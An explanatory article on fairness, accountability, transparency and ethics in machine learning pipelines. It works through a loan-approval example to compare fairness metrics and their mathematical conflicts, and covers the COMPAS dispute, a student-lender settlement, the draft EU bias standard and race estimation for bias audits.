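# Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics (FATE) in the Design of Machine Learning Pipelines

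## What FATE means and where it applies in a pipeline

Fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE) is a set of demands that researchers, regulators and some companies make of computer systems that use data about people to make decisions about them. Roughly, fairness means that a system should not treat some groups worse than others without good reason, and accountability means that some person or organisation should answer for what it does. Transparency means that people should be able to find out how it reaches its results, and ethics means that its makers should respect privacy, the law and the other interests of those whose data they use. Banks, employers, hospitals, courts and schools use such systems. Many use machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote.

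The learned rule is the model. It sits in the middle of the pipeline, which runs from collecting data to the final action someone takes.

### One pipeline, from application to repayment

Suppose a lender receives more personal loan applications than its staff can read. It wants a model that estimates each applicant's chance of failing to repay.

The first stage is collection, in which the lender gathers each past borrower's application, credit bureau file and repayment record. This data is already incomplete, because applicants the lender refused have no repayment record, and people who never applied, perhaps because the lender had no branch near them, do not appear at all.

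Each past example then needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to predict. Someone has to decide whether "default" means, say, one missed payment or ninety days of arrears. A lender may also use its loan officers' old decisions as labels, and the model then learns to imitate the officers. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist who directed Columbia University's Data Science Institute, notes that if the bankers who made a set of loan decisions were racist or sexist, the data will carry their bias.

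Cleaning means removing duplicates, correcting errors and filling gaps. Suppose some applicants have no recorded income for last year. The lender can drop them or assign them an average, but if the gaps are more common in one group than in another, either choice will affect that group more. Engineers then select the features, which are the inputs the model will use, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its estimates fit the labels, and the engineers test the result on examples they held back from training.

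The model outputs a number, such as an 8% chance of default, and the lender has to set a threshold to turn that number into a decision. Lowering the threshold for refusal from 10% to 7% would turn away applicants who score between the two, without any change to the model. The decision may also involve fixed eligibility rules, a member of staff who can overrule the score, an interest rate, and a letter that gives reasons for a refusal.

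The last stage is feedback. Borrowers repay or default, and their records go into the next round of training. Refused applicants produce no repayment record, so the lender rarely learns when it was wrong to refuse someone.

Laña, Sanchez-Medina and colleagues (2020), in *From Data to Actions in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, group the same work into five stages: acquisition, preprocessing, modelling, prescription (deciding what to do with the model's output) and adaptation (updating the model as the world changes). They criticize most studies in their field, transport, for stopping once the model performs well, without reaching prescription. This leaves a gap, because a pipeline affects people only when somebody acts on its output.

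### The vocabulary of discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids or limits discrimination. In American lending, the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers race, colour, sex, age and national origin among other factors, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

A proxy is an input that correlates closely with a protected attribute but is not one itself. Where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, a postcode carries information about race, so a lender that deletes the race column but keeps the postcode still has some information about race in its data.

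Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when a lender asks women for a larger deposit than men. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. News reports can omit the condition about justification. Good Morning America, for example, describes disparate impact as policies that look neutral but tend to harm certain groups disproportionately. Almost any income requirement would meet that description. Under the fuller definition, a lender can defend the requirement by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose.

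### Where the acronym came from

In 2014, researchers in machine learning and the social sciences began holding yearly workshops on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). Wing credits a group at Microsoft Research in New York with adding the "E" for ethics to form FATE. On its web page, *FATE* (2017), the group says that it wants computational techniques that are both innovative and responsible, and that it draws on sociology, anthropology, political science and law as well as computing. A larger academic conference started in New York in 2018 under the name FAT*. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) sponsors it, and it is now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Its title has never included ethics.

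In a post written shortly before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, Wing added an "S" to FATE for safety and security, making it FATES. She wrote that she did not know whether her six properties captured everything, and that they were not independent, since transparency can make a system safer and accountability can make it fairer. The "S" has not become standard, and later work in transport, education and public health used the original four letters.

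### From a list of values to a property of pipelines

So far, FATE has meant a research community and its concerns. Laña and colleagues define it more like an engineering requirement. They write that FATE refers to the design of pipelines whose internal operations can be "explained, accounted and critically examined" for the consequences of bias in matters of privacy, fairness and ethics. They wrote this definition for transport systems, such as those that forecast traffic or time signals, but its wording is not specific to transport.

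Because this description includes "internal operations", a lender cannot meet it by publishing its model's accuracy or showing that its approvals are evenly distributed if nobody can reconstruct how the pipeline reached its decisions.

Laña and colleagues name four purposes that the extra information should serve:

- Foreseeing unfair consequences. The user should be able to gauge what will follow from acting on the output, and to spot cases where bias in the data would pass into decisions. The lender would estimate who loses out at a 10% threshold before it adopts one.
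- Keeping a record of the intermediate decisions. When a result turns out badly, someone can then trace it back through the steps and correct the faulty one. The same purpose includes reliability: identical inputs should give identical outputs.
- Showing why an output arose. This covers which inputs weigh most, and also the borderline cases, where a slight change in one input would flip the decision.
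- Supervising the lawful and ethical use of data. Here they include catching illegal uses, protecting personal data that third parties handle, and certifying that the output does not favour inequalities of gender, religion or race.

The formulation is imprecise in places. The last purpose partly repeats the aim of foreseeing unfairness, and a leak of someone's records is a harm but hardly a bias. Laña and colleagues also use "differential privacy" for the general concern that data may identify the people they describe, whereas the term normally means a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a computation's output.

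They ask that protected features stay protected once the pipeline is in place, with no possibility of reverse engineering, and they name explanation techniques as one possible route for an attacker. This puts transparency in tension with privacy, because the tools that show an applicant why the lender refused her may also help someone else recover facts about the people in the training data. They present all this as a direction for research that transport studies had scarcely considered, not as a method with results.

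### What each letter asks, and of whom

A fair pipeline avoids unjustified bias against people or groups. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes individual fairness, under which similar people receive similar treatment, from group fairness, under which outcomes or treatment are comparable across demographic groups. Researchers have turned both ideas into formulas, which often conflict. Wing raises the prior question of whether fairness should apply to the data, the algorithm, the model that the algorithm produces, or the outcome for a given person. In education, *FATE in MMLA* (Jin, Echeverria and colleagues, 2024) extends the requirement to the screen on which a teacher or student reads the results, because a slanted chart can misrepresent a sound analysis.

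The definitions do differ on accountability. Wing defines it as determining and assigning responsibility, "to someone or something", for a judgment made by a machine. She shows how hard this can be with AdFisher, a research project that found Google showed ads for high-paying jobs to men more often than to women. The finding alone does not establish the cause. The advertiser might have targeted men, Google might have programmed the difference, or its system might have learned it from what men and women clicked on. Other advertisers might also have outbid this one for women's attention, or an outsider might have interfered.

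Wang and colleagues start with the idea that people should be able to audit a system and trace its outcomes. They also discuss measures that hold its creators, designers and users responsible, and warn of the "many hands" problem, in which so many parties contribute that no one is clearly responsible. Jin and colleagues report that some scholars consider a system accountable once it can be explained, while others want its providers to answer for its decisions. They add that researchers still disagree about whether an AI system could share responsibility with humans. The difference matters to a borrower who is turned down, because a lender may be able to trace exactly why the loan was refused and still have nobody with a duty to correct the decision.

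Transparency means openness about how a result came about, but sources disagree about who it is for. Wing focuses on the end user. Wang and colleagues refer to "relevant parties", such as patients and healthcare providers. Jin and colleagues describe a three-tier index for educational systems, based on whether specialists in algorithms, specialists in the subject, or ordinary teachers and students can understand the system. A table of feature weights could be useful to the lender's statisticians but meaningless to the applicant.

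Ethics is the least precisely defined of the four terms. Wing divides it into care over how people collect and use data, and the moral choices that machines will have to make, such as whom a self-driving car should endanger when every option would hurt someone. Wang and colleagues define it as responsibility and trustworthiness in line with human rights, and they treat privacy and confidentiality as separate principles outside FATE. Jin and colleagues count privacy and informed consent among its main concerns. They interviewed 14 nursing students who had worn microphones and position sensors in training exercises and then seen visualisations of their own data. They concluded that researchers should treat consent as a matter of degree that they can measure and revisit, rather than a single yes or no. Fourteen students are a small sample for a general rule, but a similar problem arises when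 borrowers accept a lender's terms without reading them.

Because definitions of FATE differ, two lenders can both truthfully say they meet it when only one has looked at privacy. A lender that adopts the term has to write down what it means by each letter.

### Why a check of the model alone falls short

Suppose the lender's eligibility rule rejects 5% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B before its model scores anyone. The model then approves 60% of the remaining applicants in each group. Overall, the lender approves 57% of applicants from group A (0.95 × 0.60) and 42% from group B (0.70 × 0.60), but an examiner who tests only the model will find no gap in approval rates.

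That example uses invented figures but describes a real arrangement. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations (ABA Banking Journal, *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, 2025), and no court ruled on them. The Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* is the agreement itself, and its details cover almost every stage of the pipeline.

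Earnest's process had two screening stages before the final risk score, and both used "knockout rules", conditions that an applicant had to meet to be eligible. Until June 2023, one such rule automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. It applied before the applicant had submitted a full application, and nobody assessed whether he or she could repay. After the score, Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. But the Office alleges that until 2018 underwriters could override the model at their own discretion, on both approval and price. Earnest had no written policy on how underwriters should decide on exceptions and no set practice for recording them. For example, an underwriter could give a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm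 even when the score indicated a higher rate. A test of the model would have missed both the green card rule and the underwriters' overrides.

It might have caught the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which former students of the applicant's college default on their loans. Earnest used this rate as an input for refinancing loans until September 2017. The rate is calculated from other people's repayments, without reference to race, yet the Office alleges that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The allegations include no approval rates by group, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect.

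According to the Office, Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce the decisions of the refinancing process. This is a clear example of the labelling problem. If an examiner had compared such a model with those past decisions, close agreement would have looked like accuracy, even though the past decisions were themselves in dispute. Separately, staff chose the reasons given in refusal letters from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some of the educational inputs the models used, and when the true reason was missing they picked another.

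The law on one of these points changed in April 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, removed the "effects test" from *12 CFR Part 1002* and stated that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. In October, the National Consumer Law Center announced a second suit, in which it represents the plaintiffs (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The American Bankers Association has filed a brief supporting the CFPB, according to its ABA Banking Journal.

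Massachusetts based part of its case against Earnest on the federal Act, but it also alleged that using the college default rate was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. American Banker lists Massachusetts, California and New Jersey among the states that keep strict rules against discrimination. For now, where an applicant lives partly determines whether a lender could face a claim over a neutral rule with unequal effects.

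## Writing requirements that can be tested

Before a lender collects any data or chooses a fairness measure, it has to decide whether to build the model. That question is easiest to ask early, because once a project has a budget and a launch date, the people working on it will mostly discuss how to make the system fair, and few will suggest dropping it.

### Whether to build

A model's target, the thing it predicts, must be measurable. A lender can measure repayment fairly well because it leaves a record, but a criminal court that wants to predict crimes can only count arrests. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes recidivism, or reoffending, as future arrest. If police in one district arrest people for conduct that police elsewhere ignore, a model trained on arrests will overstate the risk that people from that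 district pose. A fairness test that treats arrests as the truth will miss this error because it uses the same flawed measure.

A measurable target can also be the wrong one. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation of Facebook job ads by the campaign group Global Witness. In France, women received 93% of the showings of preschool teacher ads and 6% of the showings of mechanic ads, although the listings targeted neither sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, told the French equalities regulator that its algorithms simply try to reach the people most interested in an ad. That may be true, but a job ad should also reach qualified people who have not yet shown interest, and a more accurate model of interest would not help them.

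Even a good target may not justify a model. A prediction is useful only if it leads to better decisions than the existing rule. If a lender's model picks out good borrowers no more reliably than a simple limit on debt relative to income, the lender takes on the risks of a model without any benefit. The data may also contain too few records for some groups. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), a data scientist reports that his team had too few customers with incomes above ten million dollars to model them, so it treated them as outliers. This probably does little harm to very rich customers, but members of a small ethnic minority with equally few records might not get loans. The lender may do better to have staff read those applications.

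Someone also has to ask who is harmed by mistakes. When a lender refuses a person who would have repaid, the applicant goes without the loan. When it approves a person who then defaults, the lender loses money and the borrower's credit record is damaged. What a score is used for matters as much as the score itself. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that some American criminal justice agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A high score may bring a benefit there, whereas in sentencing it may bring a longer term.

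Finally, people affected by a system may know things that its designers do not. Mantelero's (2026) *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advice note for researchers on EU-funded projects, includes a section on participation in its method. Developers seem to consult a narrower group. Ten of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said they gathered fairness requirements from stakeholders or experts, but they mostly named supervisors, colleagues and clients.

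### From a vague aim to a requirement

If the lender goes ahead, it needs a fairness requirement, which *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) defines as an explicit, verifiable and context-specific statement of how a system should treat people equitably. Boufaied and colleagues give an example of an inadequate requirement, that a loan approval system treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". Developers could not test this, and read literally it would stop the lender from looking at income.

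European law does not supply the missing definition. Legal scholars Davis and Schwemer examined how four EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), use the word "fairness". In their abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), they say the word's legal meaning is still unclear.

To make the aim testable, the lender has to name the groups it will compare, the measure, the largest gap it will accept, the test that would detect a larger gap, and a person who must act on the result. It might write:

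*Among applicants who would repay, the approval rates for women and men may differ by at most three percentage points. The analytics team will test this before launch and every six months, on at least 1,400 such applicants of each sex. If the test fails, the head of consumer credit must suspend automated refusals until the team has found the cause.*

An advantage of stating these figures is that people can challenge them. A board member can object that three points is too many, and a statistician can object that 1,400 people are too few. Without a stated tolerance, the lender could call any gap it found small.

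The requirement should also give its measure as a formula, because the names are used inconsistently. Most researchers use "demographic parity" and "statistical parity" for the same thing. Boufaied and colleagues do so in their introduction, but a few pages later they describe the two as separate measures that a system can hardly satisfy at the same time.

### Four measures and one set of applicants

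In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans. An applicant is qualified if they would repay. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 300. The model approves 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, approved (true positives, TP) | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, refused (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 60 |
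| Unqualified, approved (false positives, FP) | 50 | 70 |
| Unqualified, refused (true negatives, TN) | 450 | 630 |
| Total approved | 450 | 310 |

Each measure compares a different fraction from this table.

- **Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates. The selection rate is (TP + FP) / N, where N is the number of applicants in the group. It is 45% in A and 31% in B, so the model fails.
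- **The four-fifths rule** is a looser version. It divides the lower selection rate by the higher one and looks for a result of at least 0.8. Here 31 / 45 = 0.69, so the model fails again. US federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as a rough check on hiring procedures, and a low ratio is a reason to investigate, not proof of illegal discrimination.
- **Equalized odds** requires equal true positive rates, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), and equal false positive rates, FPR = FP / (FP + TN). These are 80% and 10% in both groups, so the model passes.
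- **Predictive parity** requires equal precision, also known as positive predictive value: PPV = TP / (TP + FP). Of the people the lender approves, 88.9% in group A will repay and 77.4% in group B, so the model fails.

The same model is therefore fair or unfair depending on which requirement in the document one applies. There is a reasonable argument for each measure.

Demographic parity suits a lender that distrusts its own records of who is qualified, because the calculation does not use them. Chouldechova considers it a natural choice for jobs or university admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. In the example, achieving parity by approving 45% of group B would mean making 450 loans to a group with only 300 qualified applicants, so at least 150 of the borrowers would default.

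The four-fifths rule is quick to compute and easy to explain, but its result depends on whether the examiner counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.84 and the lender passes, even though it refuses the second group four times as often.

Equalized odds reflects the idea that people who will behave the same way should face the same chance of a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues, who study a version of it for scores, point out that people who never reoffend have done nothing to warrant a higher score than similar people in another group. Some lenders might want only half of the measure, equal true positive rates, which Napolitano and others call equal opportunity. It requires that qualified applicants in each group have the same chance of approval, but ignores the rate at which unqualified applicants are approved.

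Predictive parity matters most to whoever relies on the decision. If approved applicants in group B default more often than those in group A, a loan officer has an incentive to treat approvals differently by group. Yet a lender can achieve predictive parity while rejecting most of the applicants who would repay. Suppose it approved only 90 people in group B, 80 of whom would repay. Its precision would be 88.9%, the same as in group A, but it would have approved only 80 of the 300 people who would have repaid.

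The measures also differ in the data they require, which may determine which one is chosen. A lender can compute selection rates from its decisions alone. It needs repayment records to compute precision, but only for people it approved. To compute equalized odds, it also needs outcomes for the people it refused, which it can normally only estimate.

### Why the measures conflict

A lender might hope that a better model would pass every test. In general it cannot, and the reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its applicants who are qualified. The counts of true and false positives are then:

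TP = N × p × TPR

FP = N × (1 − p) × FPR

Dividing the second line by the first removes N:

FP / TP = (1 − p)/p × FPR/TPR

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), so (1 − PPV)/PPV is also equal to FP / TP. Putting the two expressions together and solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova published this equation with 1 − FNR, which equals TPR. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of qualified people the model misses.

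Suppose the lender wants both groups to have the same precision and the same true positive rate. Then the only term on the right side of the equation that differs between the groups is p/(1 − p), which is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B, so B's false positive rate must be 0.43 times A's. With a precision of 88.9% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, the false positive rate is 10% in A and 4.3% in B. Raising it to 10% in B at the same precision would require a true positive rate of 187%, which is impossible.

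Equal precision would not satisfy a supporter of demographic parity either. The lender would approve 270 applicants in group B (240 qualified and 30 unqualified), which would lower the selection ratio from 0.69 to 0.60.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. The first of their three conditions is calibration within groups. For example, about 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 70% should have the predicted property. The second is that people who have the property should receive the same average score in each group, and the third is the same requirement for people who lack it. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

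Nguyen and colleagues write that, under the impossibility result, meeting all three conditions requires both a perfect algorithm and identical groups, but for this theorem either perfect prediction or equal base rates is enough. Equal base rates may not help much, because one way to meet the conditions is then to give everyone the same average score, which is useless for choosing among them.

The proof does not depend on how anyone computes the scores. It applies to software and to a committee of loan officers who write down probabilities, so a lender cannot avoid the conflict by going back to human judgment.

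Calibration is close to predictive parity but not the same. Suppose most approved applicants in group A have a 95% chance of repaying, and most in group B have an 85% chance. Even if every score is accurate, the approved applicants in group A will repay more often.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool used in American courts that scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that the tool, developed by the company Northpointe, was biased against Black defendants. In their analysis, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been labelled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely to have been labelled low-risk as white defendants who did.

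"Positive" here refers to an unwelcome result, a high-risk label. A defendant who gets that label from the tool but does not reoffend is a false positive, and bears the error. In lending, the person who bears the error is the wrongly refused applicant, who is a false negative.

Northpointe answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Flores and colleagues found the scores well calibrated.

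Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. She found that both sides were factually correct, because COMPAS met predictive parity at every "high-risk" cut-off of 4 or above, while its error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off. Some critics had argued that ProPublica's cut-off was too low and should have been 7, but the error rates differed there too.

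In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so p/(1 − p) in the equation is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If precision and the true positive rate were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would therefore have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

The equation requires some gap in false positive rates, but the size of the gap depends on the tool's accuracy, so the equation does not show that nobody was at fault. Suppose a tool identifies 70% of future reoffenders in both groups. If 60% of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend, the false positive rates are 49% and 30%, a gap of 19 points. If 90% do, the rates are 8% and 5%, a gap of 3 points. A more accurate tool would therefore have wrongly labeled far fewer people high-risk and narrowed the gap between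 the groups. The base rates are also open to question, as any count of arrests is.

Chouldechova, who calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", also considered how a gap in false positive rates would affect people. Suppose a court gives high-risk defendants three years and low-risk defendants one. Among those who would not have reoffended, the difference in average sentence between two groups is two years multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With rates of 40% and 20%, the group with the higher rate would serve nearly five months longer on average. The same gap would have a very different effect if the high-risk label led to a place on a training course.

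### How far a tolerance helps

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which no lender needs. If base rates are close, the conflict can be too small to matter. Suppose 50% of group A and 45% of group B are qualified, and the model again has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. Precision is then 88.9% for A and 86.7% for B, and the selection rates are 45% and 41.5%, a ratio of 0.92. If the lender allowed gaps of up to five percentage points, the model would pass all four tests.

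Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, prediction must approach perfection or the base rates must approach each other. The result rules out very small gaps when base rates differ widely and prediction is poor, but it does not by itself show whether a five-point gap is achievable in a particular case.

In the original example, where base rates are 50% and 30%, a model can meet both equalized odds and predictive parity with a tolerance of five percentage points, even though the exact versions are incompatible. Suppose the lender applies a stricter threshold to group B, so that the model approves 75% of the group's qualified applicants and 6% of its unqualified ones. That is 225 and 42 people, which gives a precision of 84.3%. The gaps from group A are then 5 points in the true positive rate, 4 in the false positive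 rate and 4.6 in precision, all within the tolerance.

Fifteen fewer qualified members of group B get loans, and the selection ratio drops to 0.59. Using different thresholds for different groups may itself be disparate treatment, so whether the lender could lawfully close the gap this way is a separate question. The model fails every test with a two-point tolerance, but anyone who can choose the tolerance after seeing the results can choose whether the model passes. It also matters whether the tolerance is measured in percentage points or as a ratio, because false positive rates of 10% and 6% are only four points apart, but the first is two-thirds higher.

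### The draft European standard

A draft European standard, prEN 18283, is meant to close that loophole. Article 10 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. *Standardised bias?*, published in Internet Policy Review, explains that Article 10 leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission formally requested the new standard, according to *European standards supporting the AI Act*, a page from CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations developing it. They circulated a working draft in March 2026, and the European Trade Union Confederation responded with proposals for more guidance on reducing bias. The public comment period opened in October.

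*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for the draft from the German standards body DIN, describes a broad scope. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from choices in the algorithm's design. It includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The provider develops the system and the deployer uses it. What these two organisations specify at the start therefore helps determine what later counts as a fault.

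According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, the provider must choose and justify a metric, and it must fix its error tolerances before testing. All of this goes into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The draft states that a provider cannot optimise every metric at once.

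The Charter's list is longer than the one in American lending law. It includes disability, language and property, so a lender would have to consider whether poorer applicants are a group at risk, although judging people's means is part of its business. The lender might then record the risk that it will refuse creditworthy women and choose the true positive rate as the metric, because that error harms the applicant. Precision would be a better metric for the risk that young borrowers will take on loans they cannot repay.

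The draft also requires the provider to prove that its system is acceptable. This burden of proof changes the result when samples are small. In the worked example, the lender measured a true positive rate of 80% among both the 500 qualified people in group A and the 300 in group B, so the measured gap is zero. However, the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 5.7 percentage points either way. If the tolerance is three points, neither a critic could prove that the model exceeds it nor the lender that it complies. Because the draft puts the burden on the lender, the lender has not yet passed. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,370 qualified applicants in each group, which is why the sample requirement above is 1,400.

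The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes, so the mandatory tests could miss eligibility rules like Earnest's, which apply before the model runs. Most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment will assess themselves, and applicants will have no right to see the bias profile. Napolitano argues that this leaves companies with considerable power to decide what is fair.

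### How development teams handle fairness now

Two studies from December 2025, by overlapping teams at the University of Calgary, suggest that the draft would require far more than most developers do now. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, whose projects spanned 23 countries, for an average of 45 minutes each. They recruited through personal contacts and an open call on LinkedIn, and left the word "fairness" out of the invitation to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

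Only three of the 26 reported using explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, and twelve had little or no fairness evaluation, though some answers fell under more than one heading. One researcher, discussing a Covid-19 dataset, said that a model with accuracy above 80% was fair. The worked example shows why that is mistaken. Its model is correct for 850 of the 1,000 people in group A and 870 in group B, so it is slightly more accurate for group B, even though that group fares worse on selection rate and precision.

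Eleven participants kept fairness requirements on shared platforms such as Jira or Google Drive, while ten had no official documentation and often passed requirements on in meetings. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 left it out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, and one of these delivered on time and told the customer which fairness problems remained. Four put it first, and some of them would extend a deadline to protect it.

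These figures cannot be generalized to the industry. The sample is small, and several participants worked on things like wireless communication or remote sensing, where there may be no applicant to treat unfairly. The interviewers also had to explain the concept to some participants, which may have made their later answers sound better informed than their usual practice.

Nguyen and colleagues looked instead at grey literature, which is non-peer-reviewed material such as blog posts and industry reports. They kept 65 documents from 400 search results and drew 686 relevant extracts. The most common definitions of fairness were general. Definitions based on non-discrimination or equal treatment appeared in 18 extracts, and those based on ethics and context in another 18. Formal or causal definitions appeared in nine, and statistical ones, such as equal true positive rates, in eight.

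The advice in these documents also focused on later stages of the pipeline. Fifty-five extracts dealt with model training and techniques for reducing bias, compared with 14 on requirements and policy principles and nine on fairness testing. The counts show what people write about, which may differ from what they do, and a few long documents could account for many of the extracts. Still, the counts are consistent with the interviews, which described most of the effort going into data and models and little into deciding beforehand what would count as a failure.

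One interviewee, a data science manager, said that fairness would lose priority unless it was explicitly a product requirement. Another, a software developer, was asked how his team had balanced fairness against new features. He said there had been no trade-off because nobody had written a requirement for fairness.

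## Obtaining and protecting the personal data that bias tests need

To compare approval rates across groups, a lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to, but the law often stops it from finding out. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race or ethnicity, except on mortgage applications, where federal law requires them to ask (Xin, Hooker and Huang, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, 2026). A company that makes personal loans therefore has no record of race with which to check whether it is meeting its duty not to discriminate by race.

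The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health and religion, with narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing women with men is legally easier than comparing disabled applicants with everyone else.

Teams that use fairness-testing software still have to obtain demographic data. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) lists six such toolkits, including Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and all of them need this data as an input.

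### Asking people, and letting someone else hold the answers

The simplest way to obtain personal data is to ask people for it, where the law allows, but few may answer. LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race or ethnicity, and about 6% have done so, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Those who answer are not a random sample. If people who have struggled to find work are less likely to respond, a test of job recommendations will miss many of the members whose data matter most. LinkedIn considered correcting for this statistically but decided the results would not be reliable enough to act on.

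Applicants may also fear that a lender will use their answer against them. Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, propose that a trusted third party hold the sensitive data. Applicants could tell the third party their ethnicity, and the lender could send it a list of decisions. The third party could then return only the approval rate for each group, so the lender would never see anyone's answer. But applicants would have to trust another organisation, and a single breach could expose data about the customers of many lenders.

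Airbnb uses a version of this arrangement to check whether hosts accept guests of different perceived races equally often. An outside partner estimates the guests' race. LinkedIn does the work in-house, dividing it between two systems that exchange only encrypted data, so neither can link a member to both a race estimate and a test result. LinkedIn stores only group totals, and members can opt out. It still has to estimate race, because 94% of members have not stated theirs.

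### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two facts from the US census: how people with a given surname describe their race, and where people of each race live. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

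The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that an area is home to 1 in 10,000 of all white Americans and 6 in 10,000 of all Black Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the area gives relative weights of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black. A person with that surname in that area therefore has a 2.4 / (0.6 + 2.4) = 80% chance of being Black, compared with 40% based on the surname alone.

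The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and address are unrelated. Badrinarayanan and colleagues point out that this fails for people named Kim, who are more likely than Asian Americans in general to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. The assumption also fails when relatives share a surname and live near one another.

American regulators have still relied on the method. Xin and colleagues describe a series of federal cases against car lenders, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013, and note that critics questioned whether guesses about race could justify such serious consequences. Insurance regulators in New York and Colorado are now considering similar estimates.

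### How wrong guesses change the measured gap

North Carolina's voter file records each voter's self-reported race, so researchers can check guesses of race against it. Xin and colleagues applied a version of BISG extended to include first names to 1.85 million voters and assigned each to the most likely group. The label matched self-reported race for 74% of the voters labelled Black and 86% of those labelled white, but the method also labelled 32% of all Black voters as white.

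The researchers then matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for someone of the same age and sex in the same postcode. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters'. Mislabelling shrinks the expected gap by about a third, to $1.71, because each labelled group includes many voters of the other race. The expected average is $2.08 above the true white average for the group labelled Black and $0.37 above it for the group labelled white.

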